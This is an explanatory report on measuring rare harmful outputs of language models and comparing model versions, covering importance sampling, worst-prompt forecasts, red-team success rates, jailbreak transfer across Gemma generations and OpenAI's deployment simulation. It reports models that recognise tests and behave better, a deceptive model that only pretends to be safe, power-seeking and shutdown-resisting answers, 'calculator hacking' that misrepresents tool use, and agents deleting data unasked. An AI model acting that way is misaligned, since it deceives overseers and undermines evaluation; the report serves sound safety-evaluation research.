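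The errors also varied widely from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten depending on the case, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. Repeated runs on the same token agreed much more closely, so agreement between runs does not show that an estimate is accurate. The reference figures are uncertain too, because at a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four events.

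Both studies cover single tokens, random strings and models with at most four layers. Severe events in real use involve natural prompts and long replies from much larger models. Parulekar and Liu do not claim that their results apply to such events.

### Failures nobody can find

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but it has to find examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives one particular code is computationally infeasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate: it is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ if the codes behave like random numbers.

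*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, considers the same problem for catastrophes. Red teams search for inputs on which a model misbehaves, but they may find nothing because dangerous inputs are too rare, or because the model recognises the tests and behaves well during them. A model that only pretends to be safe would still occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it would have a higher probability of catastrophe on test inputs than a safe model. A sufficiently good estimate of that probability could reveal the difference even if nobody found a dangerous input.

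The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how such an estimate might work. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. An evaluator who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million samples, while direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

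This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The Center describes a similar failure in its own early approach, which models a network one layer at a time. If two layers do the same complicated calculation, the approach can treat their results as separate coin flips and assign a 50% probability to a match that is certain.

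In 2024, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. It later reported better results on a much simpler problem. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied basic neural networks with random, untrained weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their averages, their correlations and some measures of how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how the next layer changes these quantities, without running any inputs through the network.

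On networks with four layers of 256 units, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, where sampling would almost always return zero, and it did better than the alternatives for probabilities as low as nearly 1 in 57 million. In a related test of estimating a network's average output, the most elaborate version of the algorithm did worse than sampling once the network had eight hidden layers.

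Extending the algorithm to trained networks is an open problem. Training gives the weights a structure that the algorithm does not model. Wu and colleagues expect an estimator would need a record of the training process to account for this structure. The algorithm also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and no such description exists for the prompts people send to a chatbot.

The Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that its larger aim is to train a model until the model's estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. This requires an estimator that stays accurate while training lowers its estimates.

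Even an exact estimate would apply only to the inputs the evaluator chose to consider. Inputs that are rare in testing can become common in use, because attackers seek them out or circumstances change. Evaluators can add random variation to their test inputs so that unusual ones have at least some probability, but a specific trigger may still have almost none. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens, so five random tokens match a given five-token trigger with a probability of about 4 in 10²⁴. The detector would have to raise false alarms even less often than that for the trigger to stand out.

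A deceptive model could also wait for an input it expects to see but evaluators cannot produce, such as the solution to a puzzle that nobody has solved. The Alignment Research Center hopes to build estimators that use all the information the model has about its future inputs.

### Comparing two versions

None of these experiments tracks successive versions of one model. To do that with these methods, an evaluator would need the following for each version.

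| Method | Needed for each version | Error that must be equal across versions |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over outputs | Weights and a suitable less safe variant | Harms that the variant rarely produces |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits of the target and of a less safe variant | Bend in the trend beyond the measured points |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Weights and the exact probability of each input | Triggers that the search misses |
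| Activation extrapolation and multilevel splitting | Internal activations | Mismatch between the assumed and real distributions |
| The Center's structural estimates | Weights, an input distribution in mathematical form and probably a training record | Dependence that the estimator overlooks |

In a comparison, a bias matters only if it changes. If an estimator multiplies the old version's risk by b₁ and the new version's by b₂, then

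estimated ratio = true ratio × b₂/b₁.

Suppose the old version's less safe variant produces the kinds of harm that make up 90% of the old version's risk, but the new version's variant produces those that make up only 45% of the new version's risk. If the other harms never appear in the test, a doubling of the risk would look like no change. The evaluator would have to show that the two variants represent their versions equally well, which is difficult when the update may have changed the kinds of harm.

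Importance sampling offers a partial solution, because the proposal does not have to come from the version under test. If both versions use the same tokens, the evaluator can draw one set of outputs from a single proposal and weight each output twice, once with the old version's probabilities and once with the new version's. The judge labels each output once, so it cannot label the same output differently for the two versions. Angell and colleagues do not test this design, which would still fail if the new version had harms that the shared proposal rarely produced.

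Precision matters as well as bias. To detect a doubling of one prompt's risk with 80% probability, each version's estimate needs a relative standard error of about 17.5%. With weights as uneven as in the example with A and B, that takes about 8,100 draws per version, compared with 235,000 for counting when the old risk is 1 in 10,000. Those figures are for one prompt, but to estimate an event rate, the evaluator has to average over many prompts, and the choice of prompts adds error. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

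Developers can partly check whether the estimates have the same bias for both versions by testing them on prompts where severe outputs are common enough to count, such as around 1 in 1,000. If the estimated ratio of the two versions' risks differs from the ratio found by counting by more than chance would explain, the bias has changed between versions. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a bias that is equal at 1 in 1,000 can still differ at 1 in a million.

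## What do worst-case-over-prompts measures show?

Adding safe prompts to a test can lower the event rate but not the risk on the worst prompt. Researchers look for the worst case in two ways. Some estimate the highest risk among a stated number of prompts drawn at random from a distribution, such as the requests users send, so the result depends on the distribution and the number of prompts. Others search deliberately for prompts that make the model fail, and what they find depends on who searches, for how long and with what methods.

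### Forecasting the worst prompt in a random sample

Jones and colleagues use the pattern among the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set, such as the prompts a model receives after release.

They first estimate the per-prompt risk of each test prompt, by sampling many outputs or by a cheaper method like those in the previous section. They then convert each risk p into a score, using natural logarithms:

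score = −log(−log p).

The score rises with the risk, from −2.6 at 1 in a million to −1.5 at 1 in 100 and 0.4 at 50%.

Let S be the share of prompts that exceed a given score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of S falls in a straight line once the score is high enough:

log S = a × score + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit this line to them by least squares, which gives a and b.

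The last step is to extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = a × score + b.

Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, rearranging gives

score = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints log n − b here instead of log n + b, but the minus sign doesn't follow from its previous line. It is probably a misprint, because in the example below the printed formula would turn a forecast of 0.2% into one of 99%. The formula p = exp(−exp(−score)) converts the score back to the forecast risk.

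Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has a risk of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and 1 in 1,000 has a risk of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A tenfold increase in the number of prompts then shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast risk is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

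If an update leaves the 1-in-100 risk unchanged but raises the 1-in-1,000 risk to 0.1%, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Worst-prompt risk, old version | Worst-prompt risk, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 18% |

The two versions look the same on 100 prompts but very different on 100,000. If the lines fit the whole tail, the event rate rises from about 1.3 to 15 per million. A test with one output from each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no severe outputs in either version.

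### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the results with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores and so assumes that −log p has a log-normal distribution.

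Forecasts from the ten highest scores missed the true value by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50. The log-normal forecasts missed by 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250. The forecasts from the highest scores were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average.

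The average error fell from about 100-fold with 100 test prompts to about 22-fold with 1,000. The log-normal method hardly improved, probably because it fits the bulk of ordinary prompts, and adding more of those provides little information about the extremes. Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of their misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, since they make a model look safer than it is. The main method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal ones 72%. Even if evaluators knew the exact risk level that 1 prompt in n exceeds, at least one of n random prompts would exceed it 63% of the time. So 63% is a better standard for these forecasts than the 50% that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method, and the main method is more biased towards overestimates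 than their standard implies.

The actual maximum also varies by chance. If the old version in the example followed its line exactly, the risk of the worst prompt would fall between 0.7% and 9% in nine out of ten random samples of 100,000 prompts, and no forecast could narrow that range.

The method forecast two related quantities more accurately than the log-normal method did. The first was the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a threshold between 10% and 90%, when at most a handful of test prompts, and usually none, had crossed it. The average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method. The second was aggregate risk for up to 500,000 prompts. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

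A separate experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a task such as sales or medical advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one misaligned option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of choosing that option across system prompts with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option more likely than not. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to artificial multiple-choice questions might not match what it does in open-ended use.

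### Limits of the forecasts

Most of the misuse results measure the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, or of a key word in it. The researchers could calculate these probabilities without generating any text. But a model can give the same information in many other ways, and Angell and colleagues criticise the fixed sentences as handcrafted stand-ins for the risk that matters.

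Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test closer to that risk. They sampled 100 to 500 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were off by a factor of 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten), while taking the highest risk in the test set was off by a factor of three. This is encouraging, but the risks were high enough to measure by counting outputs, which made large errors less likely, and the forecasts went no further than 10,000 prompts. An output can also contain the key word and still be useless.

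A line fitted to ten points is a weak basis for comparing two versions of a model. When the score is plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, the slope measures how fast the worst case grows. Even if evaluators know every per-prompt risk exactly, a slope estimated from the ten riskiest of 1,000 random prompts is typically off by a third or more. The old version's forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.2% instead of 1.7% if the slope were a third too low, and 6.5% if it were a third too high.

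The slopes in the example are 0.18 for the old version and 0.30 for the new one, a difference of about one standard error when each test has 1,000 prompts. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would take roughly 10,000 prompts per version, with the line fitted to the riskiest 1% of them. At 500 outputs per prompt, that is 5 million outputs. Counting severe outputs would detect the rise from 1.3 to 15 per million with about 700,000 outputs. Forecasting therefore saves outputs only when evaluators can estimate each prompt's risk from far fewer outputs. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping prompts early when they are clearly not among the riskiest, which would considerably reduce the number of outputs needed.

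The straight line is also an assumption. Extreme value theory allows three shapes of tail, and only one of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues justify choosing it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. On a Gumbel line, the worst-prompt risk never levels off, and for the old version in the example it would reach 45% at a billion prompts. If an output filter kept the risk below 1% on every prompt, the true curve would flatten and the forecast would be far too high.

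A forecast can also be far too low. Suppose 1 prompt in 20,000 contains a phrase that makes the model misbehave half the time. About five such prompts would appear among 100,000, but a test of 1,000 would contain none 95% of the time. Its ten riskiest prompts would then give no sign of the weakness, and an update that created it would leave the forecast unchanged.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. They checked their main forecasts only on sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, because measuring the true risks of billions of prompts was impractical. They expect the method to work at that scale, but this is untested.

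### How much the wording matters

Tests usually word each harmful request in only one way, but a small change in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases, not jailbreaks, of each of 309 harmful requests. They then used importance sampling to estimate the per-prompt risk of every version.

Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated risk of about 1 in 8 million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but the risk was 28% when it was asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". For Phi-4, the riskiest rewording of the same request raised the risk from about 1 in a million to 19%.

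Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to overstate the true maximum, so the researchers also checked their estimates by ordinary sampling. For 100 requests, they drew 100 outputs for the original wording and 100 for the wording with the highest estimated risk.

| Model | Requests with a harmful output, original wording | Requests with a harmful output, riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
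| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is clearly real, although some of the paraphrases changed the request a little. For example, one original prompt was a request for help to "trick" a shop into a refund, but its paraphrase was only about how to proceed legally with a doubtful claim.

A stable result on fixed wordings is therefore weak evidence that a model has not drifted. An update could make the model's responses to the original wording safer and its responses to a near-synonym more dangerous, and the test would show an improvement. Including several wordings of each request makes this less likely, but the outputs are then not independent.

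Angell and colleagues used the same rewordings to predict the worst case among prompts they had held back. If F(t) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher risk is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

For instance, if 1 prompt in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds that level is 63%, and with 5,000 the chance is over 99%. They estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were close to the actual results at the thresholds they tried.

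This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the split was random, so practically every request had some wordings in both sets. The result therefore applies to new wordings of familiar requests, not to new requests. The method also doesn't extrapolate. If none of the roughly 2,300 test prompts had a risk above t, it would estimate a zero chance that any of the 5,400 others did. By the rule of three, as many as 1 in 770 prompts could still exceed t, and at that rate at least one of the 5,400 almost certainly would.

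### The worst prompt that a search finds

Red teams adjust their prompts based on the outputs they get, rather than sampling prompts at random. They usually report an attack success rate, which depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker succeeds about 10% of the time with ten tries and 63% with 100. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten outputs per jailbreak prompt. On nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

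Two versions of a model can comply equally often when each prompt is tried once but differ when prompts are repeated. Suppose the earlier version always complies with 10 of 100 prompts and never with the others, while the later version complies 10% of the time with each of the 100. With one try per prompt, the success rate is about 10% for both. With 20 tries per prompt, the share of prompts that succeed at least once stays at 10% for the earlier version and rises to about 88% for the later one.

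Chouldechova and colleagues observed a related effect when they changed the temperature of a model on 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate on a single try was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. They also note that studies differ in how they choose the best of many tries. In some, the attacker must pick one output using their own scoring program. In others, the judge checks every output and counts the attack as a success if any passes. The second method always gives an equal or higher success rate, because a scoring program sometimes picks an output that fails when another would have passed.

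The results also depend on which model writes the attack prompts. Jones and colleagues compared prompts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, Sonnet found riskier prompts in the same number of attempts, but Haiku found riskier ones on the same budget because it could write ten times as many. Their forecasts identified the better attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

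A fair comparison of two versions therefore needs the same goals, attacker, budget, sampling settings and judge. Otherwise a rise in the success rate may reflect a better attacker rather than a worse model, especially when the tests are months apart, since attackers improve over time.

A search also tends to find the judge's mistakes, because it keeps the highest-scoring outputs, and a harmless output that the judge wrongly marks as harmful scores as high as a truly harmful one. The more prompts the search tries, the more of these errors it finds.

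### Reusing attacks on later models

An evaluator can replay the same set of attacks against every version of a model, or use the same procedure to search for new attacks on each version. Replaying attacks keeps the prompts identical, but developers may have already fixed those particular weaknesses. New searches look for current weaknesses, but they test each version on different prompts.

Mitra (2026), in *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, did both with four generations of Google's open Gemma models. A program evolved attacks against each model by altering and combining earlier ones, keeping the best attack of each type. It ran three times per model from different random starting points. Mitra then replayed the attacks developed against each model on the other three.

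| Model | Success of attacks evolved against it | Success of attacks evolved against other generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 59% | 49–52% |
| Gemma 2 | 46% | not stated in the text |
| Gemma 3 | 69% | 44–46% |
| Gemma 4 | 34% | 14–18% |

Replayed attacks alone would have understated Gemma 4's weakness by about half. The weakest model also differed between the two designs. A new search had more success against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 1, but replayed attacks worked slightly better on Gemma 1. Mitra nonetheless describes Gemma 3 as the easiest target for replayed attacks.

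Mitra concludes that safety got worse from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and then recovered. In the paper's own check, the same pattern appeared with 400 fixed prompts and no search, which contradicts Mitra's claim that fixed benchmarks would miss it. The search added 7 to 14 percentage points to the success rates.

The evidence for a decline is also weaker than it first appeared. The original paper calls the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 statistically significant (p = 0.030). The revised version, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), acknowledges that three runs per model cannot give a p-value below 0.10 in a two-sided permutation test. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and the two most extreme divisions make up 10% of them. Four runs per model can be divided in 70 ways, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.029. A developer comparing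 versions this way therefore needs at least four complete searches of each to show a statistically significant difference, and more if the two versions' scores overlap.

On cybercrime requests, attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded 3%, 50% and 92% of the time in the three runs. A developer who ran one search on each version could have seen a large change in this category even if the model had not changed.

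The judge is another reason to doubt these results. Mitra had a larger model re-mark 52 outputs. It nearly always agreed with the original judge on whether the tested model had refused, but agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether the output was harmful (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The original judge marked every copyright output in this sample as harmful, while the larger model marked only half. The near-100% success rate for copyright in all four generations may therefore reflect how the judge marks outputs more than how the models behave.

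### What a failed search proves

If a red team finds nothing, the model may be safe or the red team may be poor. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this precise by comparing two probabilities: the chance that a search succeeds against a model with an unacceptable risk, and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed search changes the odds between these possibilities by

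(1 − chance of success if unacceptable) / (1 − chance of success if acceptable).

If the search has a 90% chance of succeeding on an unacceptable model and a 10% chance on an acceptable one, the ratio of the failure chances is 0.1/0.9, so one failed search multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A fixed-prompt test would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a severe output, to provide as much evidence that an event rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the chances of success are 90% and 85%, a failed search multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If both are 90%, it doesn't change them. Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations and did not measure them for any real red team.

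Attack success rates measure how often a search works, not how well it separates risky models from acceptable ones. To detect drift, an attacker needs a success rate that changes when the model does. A very strong attacker is nearly useless for this because it succeeds close to 100% of the time on both versions of the model, and so is an attacker too weak to succeed on either.

Kaur recommends testing whether a search has this property by running it on a reference model with a known weakness. A developer tracking drift may already have one, such as an old version that produced the harm being searched for. If the search cannot find the weakness there, its failure to find it in a new version is little evidence that the new version lacks it. Kaur warns that this check can mislead if the new model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use, because the search would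 then be less effective on it than on the reference model.

The evidence is also easy to overcount. A red-teamer who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one search, not 100 independent tests. To repeat the search independently, someone has to start again without knowing what happened the first time.

If the result is reproducible and the judge is right, a search that finds one example is enough to show that the model is capable of the behaviour, though no number of failed searches can show that it is incapable.

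### Sensitivity and frequency

A worst-case measure can change long before an average does. In the first example, the event rate stayed below 1 in 50,000 in both versions, while the worst-prompt risk for 100,000 prompts rose from 1.7% to 18%. A worst-case measure also gives developers a specific failure to fix.

But a maximum depends on a single prompt, so it is unstable. In nine out of ten tests of the old version in that example, each using 1,000 new random prompts, the worst prompt would have a risk between 1 in 70,000 and 1 in 240, a 300-fold range with no change in the model. Testing both versions on the same prompts removes part of this variation, though an update can also shift the risk from one prompt to another.

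The maximum can miss large changes too. Suppose one of 1,000 prompts has a risk of 50% and the others have none. If an update then raises the risk on each of the others to 1 in 1,000, the event rate triples from 0.05% to 0.15%, but the worst-prompt risk is still 50%.

A search also doesn't show how often anyone would send the prompt it found. Jones and colleagues point out that deliberate optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones by searching among the wrong prompts. A string of seemingly random characters that makes a model fail every time may never appear in ordinary traffic.

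How much the worst prompt matters depends on the harm. A person who wants instructions for a weapon can search for a prompt that works, send it repeatedly and share it with others, so how often users send it today is a poor guide to the danger. Someone with a delusion is not trying to defeat the model's safeguards, so for that kind of harm the worst prompt in a sample of realistic conversations is more relevant than the worst prompt an expert can construct. Developers also need to know how common such conversations are.

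## How well do rates measured before release predict rates in use?

Deployment simulation uses a company's record of past chatbot conversations to forecast a new model's event rates before release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method by comparing its forecasts with the rates they later found in ChatGPT.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
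2. Have the candidate, the model awaiting release, write the next reply in a setting as close as possible to real use.
3. Audit the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of categories, fix the judge's instructions for each category, and measure how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

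The candidate model writes only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. The simulation could therefore miss harm that builds up over several turns, although simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out enterprise accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4, the judge checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content involving minors to needless requests for confirmation. Many of these failures are too mild to count as severe. Actual rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

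Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first uses the previous model's rate for each behavior. The second is based on the candidate's failure rate on OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. It converts that rate into a forecast using the relationship between failure rates on these prompts and rates in use for earlier models.

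### Forecasting the direction of change

For nine categories of disallowed content, both the simulation and the challenging prompts could be used to predict whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three updates, rates in these categories changed at least 1.5-fold 13 times. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these changes (92%) and the challenging prompts for 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

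The gap between 92% and 54% comes from only five cases. Three of them concern extremism, where no model failed any challenging prompt. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as a miss. That is a weakness of the prompts, since a test that no model fails can't register an increase. Without those three cases, though, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times. For the 14 rates that changed less than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than guessing.

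### Forecasting the rate itself

Across 60 forecasts, one per category for each of three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5-fold, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is high partly because some categories are over a hundred times more common than others, and their order changes little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a prediction that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median errors are also close, at 1.47-fold and 1.53-fold.

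The forecast and the rate measured in use also depend on the same judge, so any mistakes it makes equally often in both samples count as successful prediction. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 in every 100,000 replies in both samples for a behaviour that never occurred, the two rates would match exactly at 5 in 100,000.

In their formal test on GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming they had not changed since GPT-5.2. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, forecasting 198 per 100,000 when the real rate was 207 and GPT-5.2's had been 65. It did much worse on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 when the real rate was 322 and GPT-5.2's had been 268. The overall score measures how improbable the observed counts would be under each forecast, so common categories dominate it and the rarest hardly affect it.

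The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Looking separately at the rates that changed most favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold for all of them. A developer can't select these categories before release, when it isn't yet known which rates will change.

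There is also some doubt about how far these results count as predictions. The researchers publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before they looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. The table shows how many categories the simulation forecast better than each alternative. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

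| Version of the forecasts | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| After release, before seeing results | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Only the first row contains forecasts made entirely before release, and they were not significantly better than either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final result against challenging prompts should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

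### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.2 did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

Calculator hacking was the most extreme example of a wider tendency to underestimate rates. The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates. In one of them, the model encouraged emotional reliance at three times the forecast rate.

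To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. This splits the error in two:

forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / real rate).

The first factor, prompt-distribution error, arises because people bring different conversations to the new model. The second, environment error, arises because the simulated setting differs from the real one, for example in how the tools respond. The two errors can cancel out, so that if the old conversations double the simulated rate and the artificial setting halves it, the forecast matches the real rate by coincidence.

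Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the unrealistic test environment. In a perfectly realistic one, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the test software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's software. They say they have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later releases can show how much the fix helps.

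Developers can also estimate the environment error before release by simulating the current model, whose real rates they already know. For harassment, the simulated rate per 100,000 was 37.6 for GPT-5.2, against a real rate of 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, against a real rate of 63.4. Both simulated rates were too low by a similar factor. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of GPT-5.4's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to its real rate. Over the nine categories with published figures for both models, however, this adjustment would have reduced the typical error only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

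### Rates that move while the model stays the same

Event rates also varied from week to week within a single model's deployment. The median variation across categories was larger within a deployment than between one model and the next, but the categories that varied most changed more between models. Changes to the system prompt may have caused some of the variation within a deployment.

A developer who compares rates in use before and after an update could mistake a change in traffic or settings for a change in the model. Simulating the old and new models on the same conversations avoids this, but the result then depends on when those conversations took place. Williams and colleagues drew theirs from a long period and later concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

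### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast can cover only the categories on the list, so the method includes an audit to look for others. Williams and colleagues applied the audit retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1, and it found calculator hacking, the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Because this behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1, the result is little evidence that the audit would find rarer ones.

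An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehavior. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, but they assume that the audit catches any kind that appears at least ten times.

### Does the model recognise the simulation?

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate the model's event rates. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of thinking it was being tested, across real use, the simulation and conventional tests.

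| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| The model reasons about how others will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The simulation is far closer to real use than the conventional tests are, though its figures are slightly lower than in real use. A reply to the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests a reason. Tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, make models suspect a test, and these surprises may be more common in real use.

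These averages could still hide a problem with rare events. Suppose all severe events come from 0.1% of conversations, and the model recognises the simulation in exactly those conversations and behaves well. The share of conversations it recognises as simulated would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the forecast rate of severe events would fall to zero.

Newer results for coding agents are less reassuring. Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change files and online services, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses, and gives it access to the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time. When a judge was shown one real and one simulated run and asked which was real, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time,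 close to the 50% expected by chance. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The judge flagged Astra 34 times and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer flags than Sol, so the awareness they expressed does not explain the improvement.

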